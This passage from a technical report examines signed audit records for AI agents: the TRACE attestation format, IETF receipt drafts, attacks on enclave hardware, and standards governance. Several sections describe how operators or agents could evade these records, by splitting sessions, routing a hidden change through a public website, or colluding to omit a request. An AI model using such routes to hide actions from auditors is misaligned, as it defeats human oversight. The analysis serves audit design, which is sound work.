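               "measurement": "sha384:7be2..." },
  "policy": { "bundle_hash": "sha256:90fc...",
              "enforcement_mode": "enforce" },
  "data_class": "confidential",
  "tool_transcript": { "hash": "sha256:c35a...", "call_count": 3 },
  "build_provenance": { "slsa_level": 2, "digest": "sha256:08ee..." },
  "appraisal": { "status": "affirming",
                 "verifier": "https://verifier.example.org" },
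  "transparency": "https://registry.example.org/claim/71",
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "..." } }
}
```

The record is an Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for claims about the state of a device or program. The "iat" field gives the time of issue, here 10:05 on 14 May 2026. In the project's sample, the value corresponds to June 2025, a year before the launch. The subject is a SPIFFE identifier for the running agent. The sample has no field for user-123 or the permission they gave.

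The policy's hash identifies the rules, but an auditor also has to read the enforcement mode. In the gateway's "advisory" mode, a call that breaks the rules goes through and the gateway only logs the violation. AgenTrust's quick-start instructions use this mode. A third mode, "silent", neither blocks nor logs violations.

The auditor learns from the tool transcript in this version that agent-42 made three calls, but not which ones. The version that AgenTrust described in October adds an entry for each call, with the tool's name, the sensitivity of the data and the gateway's decision. These entries would show that the gateway allowed create_event, but not the event's title or guests.

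The hash of the model's weights would fill a gap in Nelson's model attestation, which covers only the model's name and version. But the project's sample gives such a hash for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, so an operator who calls the model over the Internet cannot compute the hash. Unlike the TRACE sample, PyPI's *Agent Manifest SDK*, which documents a companion format from OPAQUE, uses a hash for a local model and a version label for one behind an API.

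### Who signs and who checks

The processor signs the attestation report, and the gateway signs the TRACE record with a key that never leaves the enclave. The hardware therefore attests the gateway directly, but the tool calls only through the gateway's signature. The record contains the gateway's public key, and the auditor has to confirm that this key belongs to the enclave in the report. Otherwise an operator could attach a genuine report to a record signed with another key.

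In RATS terms, the gateway's machine is the Attester and the auditor is the Relying Party. The sample record contains a Verifier's verdict, "affirming", much as in the passport arrangement. However, it doesn't include the Verifier's signature on that verdict, so an auditor who relies on that field alone is trusting the gateway to report it correctly.

The auditor can instead run AgenTrust's checking program offline. It checks the signature, the record's age and the hash chain, and it can compare the policy's hash with one that the auditor supplies. If the auditor doesn't already have the approved policy or its hash, a match with the operator's copy is little evidence that the approved policy was used.

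The hash of the gateway's code is weak evidence on its own. On AMD and Intel hardware, the software inside the enclave chooses that part of the report, and the processor signs whatever it receives, so a modified gateway could submit the hash of the genuine one. The auditor also needs the measurement that the processor makes when the virtual machine starts, and a known-good value to compare it with. The comparison helps only if the measurement covers the gateway's program and not just the lower layers of software. AgenTrust has an optional configuration setting for the expected value, but the command-line options it lists for the checking program don't include one.

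The sample record does not supply the known-good value either. It has a field called "rim_uri", and RIM usually stands for "reference integrity manifest", a list of known-good measurements. The address in the field, however, belongs to AMD's service for chip certificates. A certificate can show that the report came from a genuine AMD processor, but AMD cannot know what software an operator should be running.

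### What an auditor can conclude

If the hardware is sound and these checks succeed, the auditor can conclude that a particular gateway ran in an enclave with a particular policy, and that it made the recorded decisions. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary action receipt because the operator cannot access the signing key.

Siddique cautions that attestation does not show that the policy was the right one. A policy that lets agent-42 delete every event would produce equally valid records. The record also would not show whether the model made a good choice within the rules, such as picking the right time for the meeting.

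Like Farley's receipts, the record can show that the gateway allowed create_event, but not that the calendar service carried it out. Siddique describes attestation of the tool's server as later work. The Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source project TRACE grew out of, has a similar limit. In Microsoft's example, a web service reports success but returns out-of-date data, and the toolkit logs the action as allowed and executed even though the agent has not achieved its goal.

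In the announcement by TII (2026), Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, makes the broader claim that companies can control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did". That would require every action to pass through the gateway, so the calendar service would have to refuse any request that didn't, as with Sato's governance kernel. AgenTrust also has a sandbox, labelled experimental, to confine the agent.

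An operator could also hide actions by splitting them across sessions, because in AgenTrust's example the software that calls the gateway also supplies the session's identifier. The operator could put the three deletions in a second session and give the auditor only the record of the first. Both records would be complete and valid. A public log might expose the second one, but only if the gateway registered every record and the auditor could find all those about agent-42.

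The word "runtime" in TRACE's name can mislead too. The gateway measures its software at startup and again when it reloads the policy, and by default a measurement counts as fresh for 24 hours. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running gateway at noon, the measurement from 09:00 stays the same. The research organisation MITRE considers this problem unsolved across the field. Its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at launch as well established and continuous attestation as "largely undefined". MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, separates evidence about the hardware platform, the program as installed and the program as it runs. The hardware evidence behind a TRACE record mainly covers the platform and the installed program. For events after startup, the auditor relies on the gateway's own log.

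### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the enclave's keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys using a device placed between the processor and its memory. Siddique notes that it worked on fully patched AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX machines and needed less than $1,000 of equipment. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for an enclave that never existed. AMD and Intel responded that the technologies are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

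If agent-42's operator rents a machine from a large cloud provider, the operator's staff can't easily attach a device to it, and the auditor mainly has to trust the provider. An operator that owns the server has the access the attack requires. This is awkward for TII, which wants to test TRACE in "sovereign" deployments, where a country or organisation runs AI on infrastructure it controls.

Other attacks need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in October 2025 that a malicious administrator could use a flaw they named RMPocalypse to interfere with the setup of SEV-SNP and forge attestations. In January 2026 a team at the German research centre CISPA described StackWarp, which let a malicious host disturb programs inside AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD issued fixes for both. An auditor therefore has to check the processor's firmware version as well as the measurement,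 because a machine without the fixes can still produce a validly signed report.

AgenTrust rates SEV-SNP and TDX as "high" assurance and a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) as "medium". A TPM is a chip, or a software version of one, that stores and signs measurements but does not encrypt a program's memory. In June the gateway looked for SEV-SNP first, then TDX, then a TPM. By October it looked for Azure's confidential machines first, then a TPM, then SEV-SNP or TDX. On any other machine that has a TPM as well as SEV-SNP or TDX, automatic detection would therefore pick the TPM, the weaker option. In July, Siddique reported that the project had checked its AMD and Intel verifiers against evidence from real hardware, but not yet its TPM verifier.

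Without any of this hardware, the June version could fall back to software alone. The October version does not start unless somebody turns on development mode, and the records then have a signature but no hardware proof. In version 0.3.0, the default settings in development mode could open the gateway to the network without a password. Version 0.4.0 blocks this.

Microsoft reports that the Agent Governance Toolkit evaluates a policy in under 0.1 milliseconds, but says that this figure covers only the policy engine. It excludes the time that encrypted memory, attestation and network connections would add to a call to the calendar service.

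### From OPAQUE to the Linux Foundation

OPAQUE changed its plans for TRACE several times within a few months. In June, the project planned to submit the specification to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body for open agent software. On 16 July, OPAQUE (2026) announced that it had joined that foundation and listed TRACE among the specifications it hoped to contribute. In the same announcement, OPAQUE also said it had already passed "key thoughts" from TRACE to CoSAI's Workstream 4.

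The August announcement made the Linux Foundation responsible for governance and CoSAI responsible for hosting the technical work. CoSAI belongs to OASIS, so two standards organisations with different rules would have shared the project. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE have since removed all mentions of CoSAI from their statements. The Linux Foundation's copy of the press release (2026) now has the heading "Correction". TII's announcement, dated a day later than the others, still named CoSAI as the host. The correction in Infosecurity Magazine gives no reason for the change and names no new host for the technical work.

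The partners also describe their roles differently. The Linux Foundation lists Microsoft as one of five developers. TII says that OPAQUE originated the standard, names AMD, Intel, OPAQUE and itself as founding collaborators, and describes Microsoft only as a supporter. The headline from OPAQUE (2026) names AMD, Intel and TII but not Microsoft, which it includes only under "other industry leaders". Support from two rival chipmakers still matters, because the format has to work on both companies' hardware.

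OPAQUE has business ties with both TII and the Linux Foundation. According to Channel Post MEA's *OPAQUE Acquires Cryptographic AI Technology from TII*, OPAQUE bought technology from TII for training AI on confidential data. OPAQUE and the Foundation also run the Confidential Computing Summit together, as Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026 Schedule Showcases Next Era of AI Sovereignty* (2026) shows, and OPAQUE launched TRACE there. TII's and the Foundation's support is therefore not an independent assessment of the specification, though these ties don't make the specification worse.

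### How the Linux Foundation hosts a specification

The Linux Foundation often hosts specifications through an affiliate, the Joint Development Foundation (JDF). According to the JDF, each project becomes a separate legal unit with its own members, governance and scope. Members sign an agreement, a project charter sets up a steering committee, and working groups have their own charters.

A working group's charter also sets the intellectual property terms. Trust over IP's *Working Group Charter*, from a project on digital identity, binds only those who join the group. Under such terms, a company that is on the steering committee's mailing list but never joins the working group might keep its patent rights over the group's work. The Linux Foundation used the Joint Development Foundation in 2026 for the Appia Foundation, which writes criteria for assessing AI systems.

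The August announcement promises "vendor-neutral governance" for TRACE but names no steering committee, charter or patent terms. It also doesn't say whether TRACE will go through the Joint Development Foundation. The Linux Foundation describes OPAQUE's contribution as an "open specification". The announcement points to documentation and reference implementations on AgenTrust's website and GitHub, but doesn't say that OPAQUE transferred the code or any trademark in the name.

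The existing licences give no clear patent promise to a company that wants to write its own TRACE software. The text of version 0.1 is under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it but expressly excludes patents and trademarks. The gateway is under the MIT licence, which has no explicit patent clause. AMD, Intel and Microsoft all hold many patents in this area, so whether they sign a working group's terms matters more than whether they appear in a press release.

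### Version 0.2 and one implementation

TRACE was at version 0.1 when OPAQUE launched it, and by October the gateway used a profile labelled 0.2. AgenTrust still called the gateway a developer preview and warned of breaking changes before version 1.0. The label's domain changed along with its version number, from "tag:agentrust.io,2026:trace-v0.1" to "tag:agentrust-io.com,2026:trace-v0.2", so software that checks for the old label would not recognise a new record. Two months after the contribution, the label in each record still contained AgenTrust's domain rather than one belonging to the Linux Foundation.

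AgenTrust also runs the public registry that the original sample record links to. The link is weaker than a SCITT log receipt because the auditor has to contact the registry instead of checking a proof offline. In July, Siddique listed registration in a transparency log as still under development.

The TRACE project lists only one implementation, cMCP, from the people who wrote the specification. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads from PyPI, the main public store of Python software, within ten weeks of the launch. PyPI's counts include automated downloads by mirrors and test systems, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies use TRACE. With only one implementation, nobody can yet tell whether the specification is precise enough for a second company to produce compatible records.

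OPAQUE also has a commercial interest in how people verify them. Siddique proposes that anyone should be able to produce TRACE evidence for free, while companies charge for vouching for it, as certificate authorities do for websites. He acknowledges that this could concentrate power again and that formats tend to drift towards the needs of their largest implementer. OPAQUE's companion format, Agent Manifest, is already a small example. It assigns AMD's and Intel's hardware to level 2 and OPAQUE's own runtime to level 3. In June, cMCP's support for that runtime was a placeholder that did not yet work.

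## The same action in each format: what the records share and where they differ

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example of a dispute that nobody could settle using one company's log alone. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

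Their example leaves open who was at fault, so suppose these were the messages:

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| user-123 | agent-42 | "Book a cheap flight to Vienna on 3 June." |
| agent-42 | The agency's agent | Vienna, 3 June, economy, at most €200 |
| The agency's agent | The airline's agent | Vienna, 3 June, any class, non-cancellable |
| The airline's agent | The agency's agent | Ticket: business class, non-cancellable, €900 |

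The agency's agent caused the problem by dropping the price limit and the economy class. An auditor with all four messages could discover this by comparing each message with the one before it. But the agency might deny that it ever received a limit, so the auditor needs evidence from both sides of each handover.

### Which records would expose the agency's mistake

With action receipts, each company's control software would sign a record of its own agent's call. The three receipts would cover agent-42's order to the agency, the agency's order to the airline, and the airline's call to its ticketing system. All three would probably have the decision "allow" in Farley's format, or the verdict EXECUTED in Toraman's. Unless the operator used Farley's optional preview of the input, the fare class and price would appear only as part of a hash, so the receipts alone would not show who was at fault.

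If the agency hands over its order, the auditor can check it against the hash. If the agency refuses, the auditor may still guess the order and check the guess, because an order has only a few fields, each with a few likely values. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, warns that attackers can guess predictable requests in the same way.

A newer format, *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), adds evidence about the result. It distinguishes a request the software has sent from a result it has observed, and can include a hash of the response. If the agency's software had recorded the ticket this way, the agency could not later claim that the airline had confirmed an economy seat.

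A delegation receipt would exist before agent-42 contacted anyone. Nelson's permissions have no obvious place for a price limit, but the operator's instructions, which user-123 also signs, could include "book the cheapest economy fare". That would be good evidence against a claim that the user wanted business class, but it would not show which agent ignored the instruction. The other two agents would need sub-receipts, and Nelson's method for linking those to the original does not yet work.

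Session records come closest to an answer because they contain the messages themselves. Agent-42's record would include the user's request and the order with the €200 limit, so user-123 could use it to argue that the mistake happened later. The evidence would still come from agent-42's operator, whose recorder signs it. To tell a mistake by the agency from one by the airline, the auditor would also need the agency's session record, which the agency may not want to release because it could reveal its negotiated fares.

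AUDIT is designed for chains like this one. All three companies' records would have the same trace ID, and a planned query interface would let the auditor request every record of one workflow. When one company delegates authority to another, the delegation record must be detailed enough for an auditing service on either side to understand without access to the other's systems. But the sample action record names the operation and has no field for the details of the call, so the auditor would find the agency's mistake only if the companies had also kept the messages as interaction records.

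ODIS would help the airline's agent check that the agency's agent was acting for user-123 and had permission to book. If that permission covered only economy class and the airline kept the credentials, they would show that the airline should have refused the order and was partly to blame. CoSAI's description of ODIS does not mention a record of the booking itself.

With TRACE, a gateway in protected hardware would sign a record of the agency's session. The auditor could learn that the gateway had allowed a call to the airline under a particular policy, but not what the agent had ordered. If the policy had no rule about price limits, the auditor could at least fault the agency's rules.

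In most of these formats, the company whose conduct is in question, or software it runs, signs the record. Delegation receipts are the exception, because the user signs them.

| Format | Moment of signing | Signer | Content | Log | Hardware evidence | Host body and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action receipts (Farley, Toraman) | When control software decides on or dispatches a call | The gateway or control software | Tool or action, decision, hashes of details | Optional | None required | IETF; individual drafts |
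| Delegation receipt (Nelson) | Before the agent starts | The user | Permissions, time limit, operator's instructions | Required | Optional | IETF; individual draft, due to expire on 15 December |
| Session record (Birkholz and colleagues) | At the end of the session or at checkpoints | The recorder | Messages, tool calls, results, reasoning | Optional | A goal, but no field for it | IETF; individual draft |
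| AUDIT (Kühlewind and Birkholz) | After each event | The auditing service, and sometimes the agent or service | Linked records of conversations, actions, delegations and permissions | Optional | Optional | IETF; individual draft, BoF in November |
| ODIS | Before the action, when a system issues credentials | Probably the identity or authorisation system | Principal, authority, running agent | None described | None described | CoSAI, under OASIS; draft |
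| TRACE | At the end of a session, or after each call | The gateway | Software, policy, calls and decisions | Registry link | Yes, for the gateway | Linux Foundation; early version with one implementation |

### Why signatures cannot prove that a record is complete

So far the example assumes that each company recorded every call. Suppose instead that the agency's agent ordered an economy seat, then sent a second request changing it to business class. If the agency records only the first request, every signature is still valid, but the airline appears to be at fault.

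Better signatures cannot reveal an omitted action. An offline verifier has only the records and a trusted key. If the agency presents the same records whether or not its agent sent the second request, the verifier gets the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer. The software accompanying *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) includes a test in which a chain with an omitted action passes every check, which is the correct result for that format. Chueayen concludes that finding an omission requires comparing the records with one "the issuer does not produce".

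**Sequence numbers.** Toraman and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) both number the receipts in a chain. If the agency removes number 3 from a chain of five, the gap is obvious. But numbers help only if the software numbers every action. The agency could number its fare search 1 and its economy order 2, and leave the change to business class unnumbered. It could also put the change in a second chain and show the auditor only the first.

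A booking can go unrecorded by accident as well as by concealment. *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) has the software prepare a receipt before a permitted action but sign and store it only afterwards. If the agency's server crashes just after the airline takes payment, there may be no stored receipt. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that changes something outside the system. An auditor who found a record from before the booking but none from after it would know where to look. An operator that wants to hide a booking can still leave out both records.

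If every call must pass through a gateway, the gateway can block any call it is unable to record, which Gomes Marques calls fail-closed capture. The agency's agent would then need another route to hide the second request. For example, it could change the fare in a browser logged in to the airline's website. The gateway's log would contain every call that passed through the gateway, but not the fare change.

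The airline could prevent that by refusing any request without a valid receipt. But airlines also sell to people, who have no receipts, so an agent could still get through by using the public website as a person would.

Dembowski also acknowledges that an agent can bypass the gate by creating a receipt chain without a policy. The draft wrongly claims that a missing "denied" receipt proves that nobody consulted the policy. The receipt would also be missing if the policy had been consulted and had allowed the action.

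*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes the governance kernel as an enforcement component. The kernel automatically signs a summary when each session closes and checks its own event log for inconsistencies, such as a change with no earlier declaration of intent. At the lowest of Sato's three levels, however, the kernel is a library inside the application, which also manages the kernel's key, so an operator could modify both. Even at the highest level, which requires remote attestation, the agent could still use the airline's website.

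**Matching records from the receiving service.** The airline's log would show two requests from the agency, while the agency's records would show one. This check is stronger than the other two because the agency cannot edit the airline's log. But the airline could falsify its own log. If the agency's agent ordered only an economy seat and the airline's agent issued a business-class ticket by mistake, the airline could add a false second request, and the auditor would see the same mismatch.

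To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the agency's signature on the second request, which the airline cannot forge. Gomes Marques describes a related method in which the receiving agent, here the airline's, puts a hash of the sender's complete signed receipt into its own receipt. If the agency removes its receipt from the end of its chain, the airline's copy of the hash contradicts the shortened chain. This works only if the agency issued a receipt for the request, so the airline has to reject requests that arrive without one.

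The agency and the airline can defeat this check too by colluding to omit the second request, because their records will then match. Agent-42's operator has a record of its own order, but not of anything the agency sent to the airline. Gomes Marques considers a simpler arrangement where an intermediary only forwards a signed message. If the agency altered agent-42's order, the hash in the airline's receipt would not match the original. The auditor could discover this even if the agency and the airline were colluding, as long as agent-42's operator had kept the original. If agent-42's operator colluded with the agency instead, they could sign a false order together, and every later check would succeed.

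The flight example is harder because the agency's agent writes a new order instead of forwarding the old one. The two orders are supposed to differ, so a mismatch between their hashes proves nothing, and the auditor has to read both. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) proposes that both organisations attest to the same action, which could give the auditor evidence from each side of a handover.

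Some actions have no receiving service. If the agency's agent deletes a file on its own server, no other company has a record to compare. The agent's decision to drop the €200 limit was also internal, so a complete record of its calls would show that the limit was missing from the order, but not why.

### Fifteen drafts, none adopted

The six drafts in this table come from individual authors, some of whom work for companies that sell related products:

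| Draft | Subject of one record | Signature | Hash chain | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu | One attempted action and whether it succeeded | Ed25519 over JSON | Required | 00, August 2026 |
| Chueayen | One decision on whether to send a request to a model | Ed25519 over JSON | Optional | 02, August 2026 |
| Gomes Marques | One policy decision, with extra fields for regulators | Ed25519, ECDSA or ML-DSA-65 over JSON | Required, plus an outside timestamp | 08, August 2026 |
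| Dembowski | One action, including its result or refusal | Ed25519 over JSON | Required | 00, April 2026 |
| Sharif | One event in an agent's session | ECDSA over JSON, optional | Required | 01, August 2026 |
| Sato | A summary of one session | Ed25519 over JSON | None between summaries | 01, May 2026 |

At least 15 individual Internet-Drafts define a record of what an AI agent or model did or was allowed to do. They include these six, the drafts by Farley and Toraman, drafts by Mih, Emirdag, Msebenzi, Hopley, Tsyrulnikov and Pidlisnyi, and xkumakichi's *XAIP Receipts* (2026). The count excludes drafts about permissions, whole conversations or logs, such as Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026).

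None of the 15 drafts has a file name starting with "draft-ietf-", so no working group has adopted any of them. Some may also have lapsed, since the versions by Emirdag, Dembowski and Sato were due to expire between 15 October and 24 November unless newer versions replaced them.

### Where the formats are incompatible

Most of these formats sign JSON directly. Emirdag's format puts the record in a COSE envelope, while Mih's keeps the record in JSON and uses COSE to sign only its 32-byte identifier. A program that checks signed JSON therefore needs extra code to check either one.

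The formats record a refusal differently. If the airline's policy had blocked the business-class ticket, Sharif's record would have the outcome "denied". Sahu's would have "success: false", which is also the value for a crash, and any explanation would go in a free-form field. Chueayen uses "BLOCKED", but only for requests to a language model, so the format has no entry for a blocked ticket.

The formats also conflict over added fields. Suppose the three companies agree to include a shared booking reference in every receipt. Sahu's verifiers would accept the receipts because they must ignore fields they don't recognise, but Chueayen's must reject any receipt that contains such a field.

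The formats also calculate the links in their chains differently. Sahu hashes the previous record exactly as the software stored it, including its signature and any added fields. Dembowski canonicalises the previous record again and leaves out its signature. If a database changes the spacing in a record, Sahu's link breaks but Dembowski's doesn't. Sahu's method does protect added fields, which the signature doesn't cover, except in the last record, because no later record contains its hash. Chueayen leaves the calculation to each issuer, so two companies using this format may be unable to check each other's chains without further instructions.

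Building on another draft does not guarantee compatibility either. Gomes Marques presents the compliance profile as an addition to Farley's format and says its receipts still conform to that format. But Farley writes an Ed25519 signature as 128 hexadecimal characters, while Gomes Marques writes it in base64, which takes 88. Gomes Marques also adds a third outer field for timestamps and calculates the chain differently. Software that strictly follows Farley's draft would therefore reject these receipts unless somebody adapted it.

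### Interoperability tests and costs

Seven parties tested parts of their software with each other around the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna. Steven Mih reported the results to the SCITT group in slides published by the IETF (2026). The report is not neutral, because Mih wrote one of the formats and used the same talk to ask the group to adopt a document derived from it. However, it links to public records of the tests.

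Four separate codebases produced identical bytes. Mih's project and another called APS checked each other's test data. APS got the expected result in all 6 of Mih's cases, and Mih's project did so in all 24 of APS's. In another test, developers registered the same signed statement in two SCITT logs, one based on Microsoft's CCF software and the other run by Mih's company. The receipts from both logs passed verification, although the logs build their proofs differently.

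The tests also uncovered a mismatch in how software hashed an identifier for the log. A 32-byte identifier becomes 64 characters when written in hexadecimal. Hashing those characters gives a different result from hashing the original bytes, so two programs can have the same identifier and still disagree about the log entry. Mih found that every draft sets its own rules for such details, and that developers have to resolve the differences pair by pair, which could mean as many as 105 pairs for 15 formats.

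The test most like the flight booking involved a payment and used records from three projects: a permit, a mandate and a record of the action. The organisers fixed the inputs and success conditions in advance, and an outside machine reproduced the fixed data. The projects' owners had not yet reviewed the results of the full test when Mih gave the talk.

Some of July's results may already be out of date, because the 24 November version of Mih's draft accepts only "format 4" records.

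Tests by a single company are weaker evidence. Sahu lists four verifiers as independent, but one is a compiled program that a command-line auditor also uses, and another is a set of functions in that auditor. So at most three of the four are independent, and Sahu does not say in the draft that an outside company wrote any of them.

Measurements of overhead are much scarcer than test results. Microsoft's timing covers only the policy check, and the slides from Vienna include no timings. Storage is easier to estimate. In Sahu's format, the public key, signature and link take up 256 characters per receipt, or about 2.6 megabytes a day for an agent that performs 10,000 actions a day. Gomes Marques's format also allows ML-DSA-65, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 3,309 bytes each, compared with 64 for Ed25519, so at the same rate the signatures alone would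 take up about 33 megabytes a day.

Delays may matter more than storage. A fail-closed gateway has to create a receipt before it lets a call through, so if all three companies used one, the flight booking would wait for three signatures in a row. If the signing service at any company failed, the booking would stop there.

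## Obstacles to turning a company's format into an open standard

Most differences between the 15 receipt drafts are small. For example, two companies could probably agree quickly on whether to write a signature in hexadecimal or base64. It takes much longer to agree on what a standard should cover, which was the main dispute at the IETF's two sessions on AI agents in Vienna in July 2026.

### agentproto: support for a group, but not for its scope

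Agentproto is a proposed working group on communication between agents. Its proponents, from companies including Nokia, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, wanted a protocol that maintains a long interaction while agents exchange text, speech and files. In one example, an agent is booking a business trip when its user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the message has to reach several companies' systems halfway through the job. The proponents also wanted a "framework" to describe how this protocol would fit with other groups' work on identity, permissions and discovery.

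The chairs asked eight questions at the session on 23 July, and IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) list the answers:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
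| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These were non-binding shows of hands, and the minutes are a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI agent. The IETF counted 368 people at the session, so more than 150 didn't answer the question about forming a group.

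In the votes on the group and its scope, 154 people supported forming a group with this charter, but 124 rejected the scope it contained. If the same 210 people answered both questions, at least 68 of them did both. They may have expected to fix the text later. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, cautioned that "is it correct" is a different question from "is it complete".

The 124 did not agree on a better scope either. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of building blocks that would make anything new possible. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework, while Jonathan Rosenberg wanted to keep it. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour, and thought the protocol should at least give applications signals they could use in an audit.

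After the session, the chairs planned to reopen the scope on a new mailing list. A show of hands cannot charter a working group, so Hayes (2026) was wrong to report in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* that the group "was chartered". Hayes also writes in the same article that the charter still needs rewriting and a review by the IESG. In October, another group's charter listed AGENTPROTO among the groups it would coordinate with, which suggests that the IETF expected AGENTPROTO to go ahead but doesn't show that the IESG had approved it.

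### DAWN: a narrower charter after three months

DAWN is about how a program finds an agent and learns how to contact it. According to the minutes from the IETF (2026), several speakers at its session thought the proposal covered too much. Eric Rescorla said that finding agents inside a company and finding them across the whole Internet were totally different problems, and that the second was not plausible. He also thought it was far too early to ask whether to use the domain name system (DNS). Others objected that the charter left out trust, since an Internet-wide search could return malicious agents.

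Éric Vyncke, the area director responsible for the session, feared that the group would "try to boil the ocean" and was unsure whether the IETF would charter anything. The minutes record no vote or formal decision to defer, though Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, called the outcome a deferral and attributed it partly to competing proposals for agent discovery. A charter in July was never likely, because Vyncke had outlined a timetable in which the IETF's leadership would discuss the charter in October and the group could be ready for the November meeting.

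The August draft of the IETF charter *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covered discovery "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations". Roman Danyliw, the IETF's chair, blocked that version on 31 August. In the IETF's ballot record, he asks how "between organizations" differs from the whole Internet, and whether the group could ignore security properties that it only had to "consider".

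By 22 October the IETF had approved a revised charter for DAWN, which is now an active working group. The charter replaces "between organizations" with a reference to cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship, such as a company and its customers. It requires the group to protect discovery information from tampering, and excludes from its work searches across the wider Internet, the management of agents' identities and most questions of trust.

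DAWN's supporters therefore got a working group three months after a difficult session by giving up the hardest parts of the problem. Web Bot Auth, a group for authenticating automated programs that visit websites, also has a narrow task. The IETF announced the group's formation in October 2025 (*WG Action*, 2025). In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) described Web Bot Auth's problem as fairly specific and found less direct duplication between the W3C's and the IETF's AI work than one might expect.

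AUDIT, whose request the IETF declined in July, could narrow its scope in the same way, for example by starting with calls between two companies that already have a contract and leaving recorded conversations and long delegation chains for later. The drawback is that user-123 has a contract with the operator of agent-42 but may have none with the companies the agent contacts.

### What a company gives up

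A company that posts an Internet-Draft keeps its copyright but grants a licence that it cannot withdraw. Under BCP 78 (RFC 5378), one of the IETF's "Best Current Practice" documents, the IETF can publish the text and, if the draft is to become a standard, other people can rewrite it. The company can still sell software that uses its own version.

The IETF Trust used to hold these rights. In July, the IETF reported that they had moved in March 2026 to a new corporation, which will also hold rights in future contributions, and that BCP 78 still needed updating. *AGTP* (Hood, 2026), a May proposal for a new protocol to carry agents' traffic, still has the Trust's copyright notice.

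Google accepted such a loss of control with QUIC, a protocol that speeds up web connections. It had been using its own design in Chrome and on its servers for several years when the IETF formed a working group in 2016. The group replaced Google's encryption handshake with the standard one, TLS 1.3, and changed much of the rest before publishing RFC 9000 in 2021. Google then moved Chrome to the IETF's version. It gained a protocol that other browser makers and server companies would adopt, and it had the resources to rewrite its software. A small company whose main product is a receipt format takes a greater risk, because a working group's changes could leave its customers with thousands of receipts in an obsolete format.

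### Disclosing a patent and licensing it

A separate document, BCP 79 (RFC 8179), covers patents. Suppose a company has patented a way of linking receipts, and one of its engineers wants to comment on Toraman's draft. If the engineer knows that the patent covers the draft, they must disclose the patent or stay out of the discussion. They don't have to search the company's other patents.

Disclosing a patent does not give anyone permission to use the invention. The company may offer a free licence, ask for a fee or refuse to commit to licensing it. The working group can then accept those terms, design around the patent or abandon the idea.

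A patent dispute helped end MARID, an IETF working group that was designing a way to detect forged sender addresses in email, in 2004. Microsoft had applied for patents on part of the leading proposal, Sender ID. It offered a free licence, but the Apache Software Foundation and the Debian project said the terms were incompatible with open-source software. The IETF closed the group after about six months. Microsoft promised in 2006 not to enforce the patents against implementers, but by then many mail services were using a rival method, SPF, which became a Proposed Standard in 2014. A company that wants others to adopt its receipts would do better to publish an acceptable patent promise with its first draft.

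OASIS settles licensing earlier, when it sets up a technical committee. The founders choose from a fixed list of patent terms, some of which require free licences. Companies that join the committee accept the chosen terms for their essential patents, which are those that nobody can follow the specification without infringing. CoSAI, an OASIS Open Project, instead uses contributor agreements and open-source licences.

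The Linux Foundation lets specification projects choose their own licensing terms. One of its ready-made agreements, the Community Specification License, commits contributors to license their essential patents free of charge. A contributor can exclude a patent by naming it before the group approves the specification. The August announcement about TRACE did not specify any licensing terms.

A patent licence agreed in advance is safer than a disclosure for a company that wants to write its own receipt software. But neither binds a patent holder that never joins the committee or the discussion, so that holder may still sue.

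### One author, one implementation, one service

Many of the agent proposals depend on one person or company. For example, Nelson wrote the delegation receipt protocol alone, and Authproof supplies both the only listed implementation and a hosted service. If Nelson lost interest, the draft would lapse and nobody else would be obliged to maintain the software. Users of the hosted service would need another way to check their old receipts.

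At the agentproto session, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols, which suggests that authors are easier to find than implementers. Many of those present may not decide what their employers build, so the lower figure doesn't prove that companies are uninterested. Suhas Nandakumar, who spoke as an implementer, supported the work because dozens of agent frameworks each communicate differently and developers have to write custom connections between them.

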